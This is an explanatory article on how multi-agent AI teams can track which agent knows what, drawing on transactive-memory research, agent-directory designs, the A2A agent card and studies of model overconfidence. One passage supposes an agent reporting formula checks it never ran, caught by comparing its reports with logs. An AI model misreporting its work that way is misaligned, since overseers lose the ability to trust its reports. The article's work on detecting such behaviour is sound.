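# How Multi-Agent AI Systems Should Track Which Agent Knows What

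## How human teams keep track of who knows what, and how AI teams differ

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, with its own instructions, memory, tools and context (the text available to the model at each step). Developers often put several agents on one job. An orchestrator, which is either one of the agents or an ordinary program, splits the job, assigns the parts and assembles the results. To do this well, it must judge what each agent knows, how much to rely on each one and which one to ask. The other agents must make the same judgments when they need something from each other. Social psychologists have studied this problem in people since the 1980s. They call a group's solution a transactive memory system, which consists of the knowledge divided among the group's members and their shared awareness of who knows what.

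In an invented example, a city council asks a team of four AI agents how much it would save by replacing its street lamps. An orchestrator receives the request, a retrieval agent searches the council's documents and the web, a mathematics agent works out the formula for the savings, and a coding agent writes and runs the program that applies the formula to every lamp in the council's inventory. The retrieval agent finds a notice that the electricity tariff rises in July. No other agent has the notice in its context. The final estimate will use the right tariff only if whichever agent needs the figure can find out that the retrieval agent has it, asks for it and accepts the answer. Here, an agent "knows" something if it can reliably produce it or act on it, whether that ability comes from the model's training, a document in its context or a tool.

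### From couples to computer networks

The psychologist Daniel Wegner and two colleagues proposed the idea of transactive memory in 1985 to describe couples. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Erber and Raymond, 1991) gives the example of a blackout, in which a person who doesn't know where the candles are can find them by asking the partner who does. Each partner remembers some things in detail and, for the rest, remembers only that the other knows them. The paper compares this with computers that have physically separate memories, which can share what they store if each keeps a directory, a short, up-to-date record of what the others hold. The term "directory" suits agent teams even better than couples, because an agent team's directory can be an actual file.

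People begin their directories by guessing what a stranger is likely to know from stereotypes about age and sex. Wegner and colleagues call these guesses default settings. Partners may later negotiate better entries, so that whoever agrees to pay the bills becomes the source for questions about money. They also learn about each other's expertise by talking about their pasts and tastes, and they keep track of who had access to a piece of information by noticing who heard it first, who spent longest with it, and who heard it most recently.

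To test whether couples divide up remembering, researchers recruited 59 couples who had been dating for at least three months. They kept some couples together and split up the others, pairing each person with a stranger of the opposite sex. Each pair silently studied 64 sentences, each containing an underlined item from one of seven categories, such as science, food or television. The researchers told some pairs, but not others, which partner was the "expert" for each category. All the pairs expected to be tested together, but the partners wrote down what they remembered separately, and the researchers counted an item if either partner had recalled it.

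| Mean items recalled per pair | No categories assigned | Categories assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Real couples | 31.40 | 23.75 |
| Strangers | 27.64 | 30.14 |

Couples outperformed strangers when no categories were assigned, but the difference was only just significant (p < .05 on a one-tailed test), and Wegner and colleagues concede that the result is not particularly robust. When categories were assigned, strangers outperformed couples, and the evidence for this is stronger (p < .005). Wegner and colleagues attribute the reversal to interference between the couples' existing division of labour and the one the experimenters imposed, which left partners following neither consistently. An explicit assignment can therefore do harm when it conflicts with a working directory of who knows what. Partners could not consult each other during the test, so the experiment shows how pairs divide up learning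 but not how they ask each other for information.

The same study gives a rough idea of how good people's directories are. When asked which partner knew more about each of the seven categories, real couples agreed on 5.52 of them on average. Strangers, who had little to go on beyond the other person's sex, agreed on 4.04. Chance alone would produce 3.5, so the defaults evidently helped strangers only a little.

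Wegner (1995) extended the comparison with computers, using the design of computer networks to list three things a group has to do. It has to learn who knows what (directory updating), assign items of information to the members who should hold them (information allocation), and use its knowledge of who knows what to plan how to find an item (retrieval coordination).

In the street-lamp job, each process can fail separately. Directory updating fails if nothing in the directory shows that the retrieval agent has read the tariff notice, and the coding agent may then fall back on an old tariff from its training data. Allocation fails if the retrieval agent passes the notice to the mathematics agent, which has no use for a particular price, but not to the coding agent, which needs it. Even when the directory is correct, the coding agent may ask the mathematics agent for the tariff and get a plausible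 but made-up number. Someone debugging the team needs to know which failure occurred, and can't tell from the final estimate because the wrong tariff looks the same in every case.

### The radio experiments

Work groups often lack the years that couples have to learn each other's strengths, so Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) tested whether a brief period of training together could produce a transactive memory system in a group of students. *Training People to Work in Groups* (Moreland, Argote and Krishnan, 1998) describes that experiment and two follow-up experiments in detail.

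In the original experiment, 90 business students worked in same-sex groups of three to assemble the AM part of a radio from a kit, inserting dozens of transistors, resistors and other components into a circuit board and wiring them together. In half of the groups, the members trained together. They watched a demonstration of about 15 minutes, then practised on one radio for up to 30 minutes. In the other half, each member received the same training alone, without knowing who their teammates would be. A week later, every group wrote down what it remembered of the procedure, then had up to 30 minutes to build a radio without notes. The best groups won cash prizes.

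The groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and made fewer assembly errors, but they were no faster. To find out why they did better, two judges watched videotapes of the groups at work. They rated each group on how much its members remembered different parts of the assembly (memory differentiation), how smoothly they worked together (task coordination), and how much they trusted each other's knowledge of radios (task credibility). The judges also assessed motivation, cohesion and social identity, which they measured by how often members said "we" and "I".

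Scores for differentiation, coordination and credibility went up and down together, so the researchers averaged them into one index of transactive memory. In regressions, joint training predicted fewer errors and a higher index. When training and the index went into the same regression, the index still predicted errors but training no longer did. This pattern did not appear when social identity replaced the index. This suggests that joint training helps by building a transactive memory system. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because the judges rated the same sessions in which the groups made or avoided their errors. A group may have looked well coordinated only because it made few mistakes.

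The second experiment, with 186 students, tested whether training together helps merely because people get over the awkwardness of a new group, or because they pick up habits that would help in any group. It repeated the two original conditions and added two more. In one, people trained individually and then did a team-building exercise with their group, writing a quiz for would-be student mentors. In the other, people trained in groups but learned at the end of the session that the experimenters would reshuffle everyone before the test. The groups that trained together and stayed together recalled more and made fewer errors than those in the other three conditions, which did not differ from one another. Joint training had apparently given members knowledge about particular colleagues, which was no longer useful when those colleagues changed.

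General skills may still help. In *The Effects of Team-Skills Training on Transactive Memory and Performance*, Prichard and Ashleigh (2007) gave eight three-person teams a course in skills such as problem-solving, goal setting and role allocation before training them on a task. Those teams scored higher on transactive memory and performance than eight teams that did not take the course. Sixteen teams is a very small sample. The course may also have worked by prompting members to find out sooner what the others could do, in which case the two findings do not conflict.

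The third radio experiment examined the directories themselves. Again, 78 students trained together or apart, but at the test each unexpectedly had to build a radio alone. Beforehand, they answered questions about their groupmates. Those who had trained together described one another's strengths and weaknesses in more detail, thought less of the necessary knowledge was shared by the whole group, and expected members' errors to differ more. Because everyone then built a radio alone, the researchers could also compare beliefs about each person's skill with that person's performance.

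For agent teams, the most useful result comes from a follow-up study by Richard Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky in 2000, which tested whether members have to interact to learn who is good at what. Some groups trained individually, and before the test the experimenters gave their members written notes on how each of them ranked in the skills the task required. These groups showed stronger transactive memory and performed better than groups that trained individually without the notes, which suggests that the notes substituted for joint training. Yan, Hollingshead and colleagues (2021) reviewed 64 empirical studies in *Communication in Transactive Memory Systems* and reached the compatible conclusion that such systems form through communication about expertise, but that members need not talk to each other directly. A written directory can partly replace a shared history if it is accurate. The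 experimenters in 2000 could supply accurate notes because they had watched their subjects, and whoever sets up an agent team also needs a source for this information.

### Specialization, credibility and coordination

Having judges rate videotapes doesn't work in an office, so researchers who wanted to study real teams needed a questionnaire. Most now use the one in *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field* (Lewis, 2003). Lewis turned the judges' three ratings into 15 statements, five for each dimension, and tested them on 124 laboratory teams, 64 consulting teams of business students and 27 teams from technology companies. Team members rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

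Specialization is the degree to which members hold different knowledge. A sample item is "Different team members are responsible for expertise in different areas." Credibility is the degree to which members rely on one another's knowledge. A sample item is "I trusted that other members' knowledge about the project was credible." Coordination is how smoothly members combine their knowledge to do the task. A sample item is "Our team had very few misunderstandings about what to do." *Measuring Transactive Memory Systems Using Network Analysis* (King, 2017) reprints the full list of items.

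One credibility item reads, "When other members gave information, I wanted to double-check it for myself," and agreeing with it lowers the score. Checking therefore counts as a symptom of a weak system. That makes sense among competent colleagues, where repeating each other's work wastes time. But the scale measures whether members trust each other, not whether they should. A team that accepts every error of an incompetent member could get full marks for credibility.

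Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, argue that specialization, credibility and coordination are signs of a transactive memory system, though many researchers treat them as its parts. The system itself consists of the divided knowledge, including the shared understanding of who knows what, and the processes by which members learn, store and retrieve it. Each sign can have other causes, so all three must appear together before anyone can infer that the system exists. Lewis and Herndon give the example of a group that coordinates well because it follows fixed plans or a formal hierarchy. An agent team with an orchestrator fits that description. Its work may pass smoothly from agent to agent because a program dictates the order, even though the directory used to assign the work is wrong.

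The questionnaire also has problems when used with people. King gave it to undergraduate project teams and found that Lewis's statistical model of how the items relate to each other did not fit the new data well. Differences among teammates accounted for 63 per cent of the variance in the overall score, so members of the same team disagreed about that team more than the teams differed from each other. This is a problem for a measure of something that members supposedly share. King's proposed replacement, a questionnaire about the ties between each pair of members, did worse, showing no reliable relation to performance across 39 teams.

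Lewis and Herndon report a consistently positive relation between transactive memory systems and group performance, in field studies as well as experiments. The best-known meta-analysis, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010) by Leslie DeChurch and Jessica Mesmer-Magnus, found that teams with stronger "team cognition" performed better. As a research summary from UC San Diego notes, however, that variable combines transactive memory systems with shared mental models, the beliefs that members hold in common about their task and team. The pooled result therefore supports a broader claim about team cognition, not a specific one about knowing who knows what. A team can share an understanding of its work without knowing which member holds which knowledge, and the reverse is also possible.

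The benefit probably also depends on the job. Lewis and Herndon argue that a transactive memory system should matter most when the work divides into parts that call for different skills, the members want the same outcome, and someone can demonstrate that an answer is correct. They expect it to matter more for carrying out a task than for generating ideas or choosing among options. These are theoretical predictions that their paper proposes for testing. The street-lamp job meets every condition. Asking four agents for a slogan for the council's campaign would meet few of them, so an elaborate directory wouldn't be worth building for it.

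### What changes when the members are AI agents

All this research relies on ordinary, unstated facts about people, none of which we can assume for AI agents. Human colleagues' skills change slowly, and they know different things because they have led different lives. People remember who gave them good advice last week, and a specialist can usually grasp a question after a few minutes' explanation.

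An operator can quickly replace the model behind the mathematics agent, rewrite its instructions or start ten copies of it, so the abilities behind a name in the directory can change while the name stays the same. Human groups struggle even with the milder change of replacing one member. In a 2007 laboratory study by Lewis and others, which Lewis and Herndon summarize, groups that did this kept using their old division of labour, and their performance on an assembly task suffered. Groups that the experimenters coached to reflect on what the group now knew avoided the problem and outperformed even groups whose membership had not changed. Other agents may have no cue that a new model version is running under an old name, whereas people can easily see that a member is new, so the directory has to record the change for the agents.

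Copying also makes a new agent's skill easier to predict. A human team may not know a newcomer's record, but an exact copy of the coding agent, with the same model, instructions and tools, should be about as good at coding as the original. The copy lacks whatever the original has picked up in its context since the job began, unless someone transfers it, so a directory that treats the two as interchangeable will be wrong about what they have read.

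Agents that are copies of one model also share its faults. If the mathematics agent and the coding agent run on the same model, they have the same training, and telling one that it is a mathematician may change how it approaches a problem without giving it knowledge the other lacks. They also don't check each other as two people would. Suppose each agent misreads one tariff table in ten. If their mistakes were independent, both would misread the same table one time in a hundred. If they always misread the same tables, both will be wrong one time in ten, and the second reading adds no protection. When agents tend to make mistakes on the same cases, their errors are correlated, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears to be. The students who trained together on radios expected their groupmates to make different errors, but a team built on a single model has much less reason to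 expect this.

Such agents differ largely in their context, tools and permissions. The retrieval agent has read the tariff notice, the coding agent can run a program and see whether it fails, and perhaps only the orchestrator has permission to send anything to the council. These differences are real specialization, and in one respect they are easier to track than human expertise, because software can log them. Wegner's couples had to infer from hints who had heard about a party first or most recently, whereas an agent team can keep an exact list of which agent opened which document and when. The list records only access, though, and an agent may misread a document it has opened.

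Trust also needs separate handling. People come to rely on a colleague through experience, which they remember. An agent that starts a job with an empty context has no history with the other agents unless someone has stored one and supplies it. How readily it accepts their claims will depend on its training and instructions, which may not reflect how reliable those agents have been. Moreland and Myaskovsky's groups were in a similar position. They had no shared past, only a sheet of notes, and the notes were enough. Agents may never have more than the notes, so they are less likely to correct an error in them by getting to know one another.

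Delegating a task can also add a lot of processing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the retrieval agent has worked through 50,000 tokens of council documents (a token is a word or a piece of one) and that the savings calculation needs another 5,000. An agent that does both processes 55,000 tokens. If the mathematics agent takes over the calculation and needs the documents for it, it must process the 50,000 again, and the total rises to 105,000. The handover then takes nearly as much processing as the whole job would take one agent. Reusing a model's earlier processing of the same text can reduce this extra work, but delegation is still worthwhile only if the second agent is enough better at the task to justify the transfer, and two agents on the same model may differ little in competence.

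Sending a summary uses fewer tokens. If the retrieval agent condenses the documents into 1,000 tokens, the total comes to about 57,000, which covers reading the documents, writing and reading the summary, and doing the calculation. But the retrieval agent has to decide what the mathematics agent will need without having done the mathematics, so it may leave out the line about July. Human groups lose facts in much the same way. This is clearest in experiments with a hidden profile, a decision in which the facts that everyone shares favour the wrong option and facts held by single members reveal the right one.

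## Deciding what the directory records and who keeps it

If a directory showed which agent had read the tariff notice, the coding agent could ask that agent for a detail missing from the summary. But someone has to build the directory and keep it current, and every agent that reads it uses tokens. The more the agents differ from one another, the more likely the directory is to be worth the work and tokens.

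### When a directory is worth having

If the agents are interchangeable copies, it makes little difference which one gets a task. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) shows that a single agent can often replace a team of agents that all run on the same model. At each step, the single agent takes the instructions of the agent that would have acted next, reads the conversation so far and writes the next message. The paper proves that this produces the same conversations with the same probabilities under three conditions: tools always give the same output for the same input, the choice of the next agent depends only on the visible conversation and the tools' outputs, and the model picks its words by a fixed rule or from shared random numbers. In tests on coding, mathematics, question answering and planning, one agent performed about as well as the same-model teams. It also cost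 less because it could reuse its processing of text it had already read.

The proof also assumes that one agent is allowed to see everything the team sees. That assumption is false in the street-lamp job if the council's contracts are confidential and only the retrieval agent may open them. A directory is then useful even if all four agents run on the same model, but it should focus on documents and permissions, because separate estimates of each agent's general knowledge would mostly be the same.

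Teams built from different models have more to record. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how a directory affects such a team. The researchers had each of 11 models from seven companies act as orchestrator on general questions that require tools, customer-service dialogues, and tasks that involve calling program functions correctly. The orchestrator could do the work itself or hand parts of it to the other models. The researchers first ran every model on a fifth of the tasks to measure its pass rate at seven skills. On the remaining tasks, they varied the information the orchestrator could get about its peers and counted how often it delegated to the peer with the highest pass rate for the relevant skill.

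| What the orchestrator could see | Delegations | Share sent to the best peer |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% |
| Company claims and public leaderboards, in the prompt and on request | 227 | 7.5% |
| Descriptions by two AI judges, in the prompt and on request | 233 | 15.5% |
| Measured pass rates, in the prompt and on request | 250 | 20.8% |
| Measured pass rates, on request only | 122 | 29.5% |

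The doubling from 14.2 to 29.5 per cent is less impressive than it looks. The researchers used the same measured pass rates to write the profiles and to decide which peer was best, so orchestrators that read the profiles were in effect given the correct answer. These orchestrators also delegated much less often. By multiplication, they sent about 36 delegations to the best peer, compared with about 48 for orchestrators that saw only names.

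Better choices of peer did not produce better results. Average scores stayed within 2.3 percentage points of those achieved when orchestrators saw only peers' names, with no statistically reliable difference. With names only, orchestrators delegated just 0.41 times per task on the general questions and 0.02 times on the customer-service dialogues, so even perfect choices could have changed few outcomes. Gao and colleagues estimate that sending every task to the best peer for its main skill would raise scores by 15 to 31 points. This is an optimistic upper bound because it assumes that peers would do as well on whole new tasks as they did in the earlier trials. A directory of models that differ from one another would probably help, but only if the orchestrator acts on it.

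### What "knows" can mean

Suppose a directory lists the retrieval agent as "knows electricity prices". This could mean that the agent's model learned old tariffs in training, that the agent has the July tariff notice in its context, that its stored memory includes a note from a job last year, that it has a search tool that could find the current tariff, or that it only has permission to open the council's supply contract. An orchestrator that needs the July tariff can use the agent's answer straight away only if the July notice is in the agent's context.

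Each kind of knowledge also changes at a different pace and requires different evidence. What a model learned in training stays the same until the operator replaces the model, and only testing reveals it. The context changes at every step and disappears when the job ends, but software can log what enters it. Stored memory outlasts the job, but the agent has to retrieve the right note, and the note may be out of date.

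A tool lets an agent obtain an answer it doesn't yet have. The coding agent can add up the savings for thousands of lamps without any of the totals in its context. The operator's configuration shows which tools the agent has, but not how well the agent uses them. Permissions determine only what an agent may do with knowledge it already has. The directory should copy them from the system that controls access and never guess them from what the agent has done before.

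### What an entry should contain

Some systems record very little about each agent. *SAGE* (2026) gives its orchestrator only the names of the agents and of their actions, and warns that orchestration can run into problems when agents have similar capabilities. *E³-Orch* (2026) gives its orchestrator a profile of each agent's capabilities, running cost and tools. Choosing between two agents that can both attempt a task requires more information than either system provides.

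An entry should cover one kind of task, because an agent that is good at algebra may be poor at reading tables. It should also account for difficulty. In *Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) test each model on 48 questions, 12 in each of four domains, ordered from easy to hard. They record the results in a grid with a row for each domain, marking a pass as one and a failure as zero. For a new query, their system weights each row by the domain's relevance and adds the rows. If a query were three-quarters in one domain and one-quarter in another, a model that passed the eighth question in the first domain and failed the eighth in the second would score 0.75 at that level of difficulty. One attempt at each question is a noisy measure, but they train the component that reads the grid to predict success rates over repeated attempts.

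The directory should record the number of trials beside the competence estimate, which is the estimated probability that the agent succeeds at this kind of task. The percentage alone doesn't give an orchestrator any measure of how uncertain the estimate is. The profile of Claude Opus 4.7 in *DecisionBench* lists compliance with policies as a strength (9 passes in 11 tasks, or 82 per cent) and keeping track of a long exchange as a weakness (57 in 73, or 78 per cent), because the labels reflect its rank among the other models. But a standard 95 per cent interval runs from 52 to 95 per cent for the first skill and from 67 to 86 for the second, so the evidence doesn't establish which of the two Claude is better at.

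The entry should also record the source of its evidence. A program that marks answers against a key provides stronger evidence than another agent's opinion. Both are usually better than claims by the agent itself or its provider, which are what a published agent card contains. The model version and the date show whether the evidence still applies. Gao and colleagues also record the version of the program that assigns each step of a task to a skill, because changing that program could alter a pass rate even if the agent stayed the same.

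The entry needs to record which other agents fail on the same cases, to show whether a second opinion is worth having. Suppose the mathematics agent fails 12 of 80 test problems and the coding agent fails 10 of the same 80. If their errors were independent, they would share one or two failures on average (80 × 12/80 × 10/80 = 1.5), but they could have the same totals and share nine. The directory therefore has to store the number of shared failures.

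The directory should record competence, honesty and authority in separate fields rather than as a single trust score, because they call for different responses. An agent is honest in this sense if its reports match what it did and what it has seen. A mathematics agent could derive the right formula 85 per cent of the time and still report checks that it never ran. Comparing its reports with the logs would expose this, but giving it easier problems would not fix it. An agent may also accurately report that it is unsure and then get the answer wrong, in which case the orchestrator should believe the report and find an agent that is better at mathematics. Authority comes from the operator, so a thousand correct formulas don't entitle the mathematics agent to send the council a commitment to spend money. A combined score that rose with each success might eventually let it do so.

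A complete entry for the mathematics agent might look like this, with invented values throughout.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kind of task | Deriving a formula from a written description, medium difficulty |
| Competence estimate | 85% (95% interval: 76–91%) |
| Trials | 68 successes in 80 |
| Source of evidence | Test problems with known answers, marked by a program |
| Version and date | Model version 4, instructions version 7; tested 12 November 2026 |
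| Shared failures | Coding agent failed 10 of the same 80; both failed 9. Retrieval agent untested |
| Accuracy of its reports | Logs confirm 38 of 40 claims to have checked a formula |
| Current context | The council's request and a summary of its documents; not the tariff notice |
| Stored memory | Notes from two earlier lighting jobs, last updated in March 2026 |
| Tools and cost | Algebra software; no web access; about 6,000 tokens per task |
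| Authority | May propose formulas; may not edit council data or contact the council |

The agent would have a separate competence estimate for each kind of task, but one record of its context, tools and authority would cover all of them.

### Three published designs

LLMA-Mem, described in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to this kind of entry among published systems. It gives each agent a profile with its specializations, estimated proficiency at each type of task, history of working with other agents and overall success rate. It also keeps team patterns, which record the types of task that a particular combination of agents suits. These are useful because two agents may work well together for reasons that neither one's own record shows. The profile has no field for the model version, the source of the evidence or shared failures.

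The success rate is the agent's successful tasks divided by its total number of tasks. If a "success" means that the team's task went well, agents that take part in every task will have the same rate, however unequal their contributions, so the directory can't help an orchestrator choose between them.

LLMA-Mem also stores records of past tasks and, every few tasks, condenses similar successes into reusable procedures. Wu and colleagues tested the whole system with four models on 100 tasks each in coding, research and database work, scoring both the results and the agents' communication. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and subject, it scored higher than having no memory, by 0.27 to 5.92 points out of 100. It beat both rival memory systems in eight. No experiment removes the profiles while keeping the rest, so it is unknown how much they contribute to these gains. The published prompt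 templates for inserting memories cover only past tasks and procedures.

CoThinker, the system in *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), builds a much more temporary directory. Six agents running on one model work on the same question in three rounds, each with a thinking style generated for that question. After every round, a language model rewrites a shared summary under three headings: what each agent contributed (the "expertise directory"), what the group agrees on, and what remains open. In the next round, each agent reads this summary instead of the whole discussion, along with its own last answer and the answers of three others, mostly those most similar to its own.

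An entry in this directory might record that one agent found three inconsistencies in the data. The entry helps the other agents find the details, but it isn't evidence that the agent is competent, because nothing checks the contribution against a correct answer. The directory also starts over with each question, so it can't accumulate a track record.

On LiveBench, a broad set of difficult questions, CoThinker did significantly better than other methods in 16 of 25 comparisons and significantly worse in three, all three on tasks that mainly involve following instructions. It made about 25 model calls per question, compared with one for a single agent answering directly and 18 for a standard debate between agents. The researchers switched off the summary for a subset of the mathematics questions to find out what it contributed.

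| Model | With shared summary | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 81.87 | 76.41 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 55.97 | 62.36 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 57.15 | 58.37 |

The summary helped one model and hurt the other two. Shang and colleagues found that the GPT models often refused to give intermediate reasoning, which left little to summarize. They suggest building the summary from final answers instead. They removed the entire summary in the experiment, so it doesn't show whether the expertise directory matters apart from the lists of agreed and open points.

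*Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that indexes past work instead of the agents that did it. The system splits each successful attempt at a task into pieces. Each piece has a key, made up of the task description, up to five steps and what the agent saw after them, and stores the five steps that followed. An agent partway through a task can search for keys that resemble its own situation and read what another agent did from there. A ranking program can then choose the most promising of the top 20 matches. The ranking still takes the source into account, because its 44 features include the benchmark scores of the agent that did the work.

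The researchers tried this with 34 models. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, the average success rate rose from 47 per cent to 55 with a plain search and to 64 with the best ranking program. On WebArena, which involves using websites, it rose from 18 per cent to 20, or two more successes in 88 tasks, and ranking did not raise it further. Agents benefited from the work of both weaker and stronger agents, and the gap in general ability made no significant difference. For this kind of know-how, a matching past situation seems to matter more than the expertise of the agent that handled it.

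The street-lamp team could use such a store to learn how an earlier agent found a tariff, but the recorded steps might contain last year's price. The store would not show who has the July notice now, or who may act on it. It also contains only successes, so an agent can't learn from it which approaches to avoid. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it has no defence against agents that contribute malicious examples.

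### One directory or several

A team can keep one central directory or let each agent keep its own. With a central directory, every agent that checks an entry sees the latest correction. If the operator replaces the model behind the mathematics agent, one edit marks the old estimate as out of date. With separate directories, the orchestrator may record the change while the coding agent keeps using the old estimate. Separate directories also need many more entries as the team grows. If every agent keeps an entry on every other, four agents need 12 and 20 agents need 380.

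They also divide the evidence. In the entry above, 80 trials put the mathematics agent's success rate between 76 and 91 per cent. If its three colleagues had each seen a third of those trials, with the same success rate, each would have an interval of roughly 68 to 94 per cent and could not tell as reliably whether the mathematics agent was better than an alternative.

If a central directory goes down, every agent loses its guide to what the others know, and if someone corrupts an entry, every agent that reads it makes the same mistake. Agents should therefore not be able to edit their own competence estimates or permissions. *Hivemind* (2026) also objects to central directories because people in human organizations stop updating them when they get busy and eventually stop using them. It proposes that AI agents working for different people share what they have learned without a central store.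 This objection is weaker within an agent team, where software can do much of the upkeep, but someone still has to check whether the agents' answers were right.

Wu and colleagues compared private and shared memories, but only with one model, Qwen3-32B, on coding tasks. The model scored 49.43 with private memories, 48.62 with a shared memory, and 48.01 with no memory. A hybrid that kept records of past tasks private but shared procedures scored lowest, at 46.92. The researchers suspect that agents retrieved procedures from others with different roles, such as a debugger following advice meant for a planner. That is a reason to keep working methods separate, but it is little evidence for or against a shared record of which agent is good at what. The differences are also small; changing only how often the system condensed its experience moved the score by up to 4.4 points.

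For most teams, a sensible compromise is to store test results, versions and permissions centrally and let each agent keep its own notes on the current job. Agents can look up central entries when they need them. In *DecisionBench*, lookup alone led to a higher share of good choices than lookup combined with putting the same information in every prompt. Any copies that agents keep will sometimes disagree. If they disagree about a model version, agents should use the one in the operator's configuration, but if they disagree about a permission, an agent should follow the stricter copy until it has checked with the access-control system.

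Competence estimates are harder to reconcile, because averaging them can count the same evidence twice. Suppose the orchestrator bases its estimate on 20 trials reported by the coding agent, and the coding agent bases its own on those 20 and 10 more. Together they have 30 trials, not 50. The directory can avoid the error by giving every trial an identifier and recalculating the estimate from the combined list, counting each trial once.

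## Filling the directory before any work is done

When an agent joins a team, the team has no trials of it to count. Suppose the operator of the street-lamp team is considering replacing its mathematics agent with one run by an outside company. Before relying on the new agent for the council's savings, the orchestrator needs some idea of how often it gets a formula right. The operator can ask the agent, read the company's claims, look for a third party's certificate, or set a test. The evidence gets stronger and more expensive in roughly that order.

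### Asking the agent

An agent's predictions of its own success can be too high on average, and they can fail to separate the tasks it will complete from those it won't. Suppose an agent predicts a 90 per cent success rate on easy tasks and 80 per cent on hard ones, but completes 50 and 20 per cent. It is very overconfident, but it correctly ranks the easy tasks above the hard ones. Researchers measure overconfidence by subtracting the actual success rate from the average prediction. They measure ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

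*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) examined both. The researchers gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model estimated its chance of solving each task and, separately, attempted it. The researchers turned off extended reasoning because a model that reasons first may solve the task before estimating its chance of success. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable models were not generally better at either, although overconfidence fell steadily within the Claude family.

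In a second experiment, each model received nine offers of work in a row, earning a dollar for each task it accepted and solved and losing a dollar for each one it accepted and failed. The researchers chose tasks so that the model had an even chance of solving each one, and they told it the result of every attempt. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the offers and made money. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. The models' choices were mostly sensible given their own predictions, so their mistakes came mainly from the predictions. Even after repeated failures, every model still expected to succeed more than half the time.

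Starting the work did not reliably improve the estimates either. In the third experiment, ten models fixed bugs in real software, with up to 70 tool calls per task, and gave a new estimate after each call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models ranked the tasks significantly better after submitting an answer than at the first step.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 software tasks that each needed changes to about four files. One copy of a model did the work. Another copy of the same model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success before the work, during it or after reading the result.

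| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99 per cent, which left almost no room to rank the tasks. The other two models ranked them a little better, but 100 tasks are too few to be sure of this. The 95 per cent interval for GPT before the work runs from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.75. All three models ranked tasks slightly worse after reading the finished work, but this difference could also be due to chance.

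One task, adding a dark-mode option to a web browser, shows how reading the work might mislead. The estimated chance of success beforehand was 45 per cent, because the agent might not find the exact name of a setting. After reading a plausible-looking solution, the estimating copy raised this to 82 per cent, but the solution failed.

The models' predictions were unreliable even when they agreed. Before the work, all three made the same prediction of success or failure for 87 per cent of tasks, but only 13 per cent of these shared predictions were right. Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the estimating copy to look for bugs before giving a number, which reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. However, GPT's estimates fell almost equally for successes and failures, so it had become more pessimistic without getting better at telling them apart.

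Newer models are still overconfident, but to very different degrees. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their success at command-line tasks from the descriptions alone. On two sets of tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. All the models lowered their estimates on the harder set, but not by enough. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that small models are overconfident on most kinds of task and larger ones mainly on difficult tasks. So an operator can't correct every agent's self-reports by subtracting the same number.

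The order of an agent's predictions is more useful than their size. Suppose the newcomer predicts a 95 per cent chance of getting a simple payback formula right, and 70 per cent for one with a tariff that changes in July. The operator shouldn't enter either number in the directory as a competence estimate, but could reasonably check the tariff formula first or send it to a stronger agent. The order is only a weak hint, since an agent with an AUROC of 0.62 ranks a success above a failure just 62 times in 100.

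An agent's early confidence may also reflect only how hard the task is, not whether a particular attempt will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) examines both in small agents built on Qwen2.5 models that do the ALFWorld household tasks. Their confidence in the first few steps distinguished easier tasks from harder ones well, with an AUROC of about 0.83. But across repeated attempts at the same task, their confidence at the outset predicted which attempts would succeed no better than chance. Asking five copies of such an agent how sure they are and choosing the most confident would therefore work no better than choosing one at random.

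### Reading the agent card

A provider's claims usually reach an orchestrator in an agent card, a machine-readable file that describes what an agent does and how to contact it. The card is part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could delegate tasks to one another. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), version 1.0 dates from March 2026 and more than 150 organizations support the protocol. The provider publishes the card as agent-card.json in a standard folder on its website, where any orchestrator that knows the domain name can find it. An orchestrator can also get cards from a registry or from its own settings.

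*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists the card's 14 fields. Eight are required: the agent's name, description and version, the interfaces through which others can reach it, its capabilities, its default input and output formats, and its skills. The provider may also add its name, a link to documentation, an icon, two fields on how callers must identify themselves, and signatures.

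Despite its name, the "capabilities" field covers technical features, such as whether the agent can send results incrementally. Claims about competence are under "skills", where each skill has a name, a description and, optionally, tags and sample requests. The newcomer's card might list a skill called "energy savings" with the sample request "How much would LED lamps save?" The protocol doesn't define what any skill means, as Ghumare notes, so the orchestrator has to work out whether "energy savings" includes tariffs that change during the year. No field gives a success rate or a number of trials. A2A also doesn't require the provider to reveal the agent's model or tools, so the company could replace the model without visibly changing the card.

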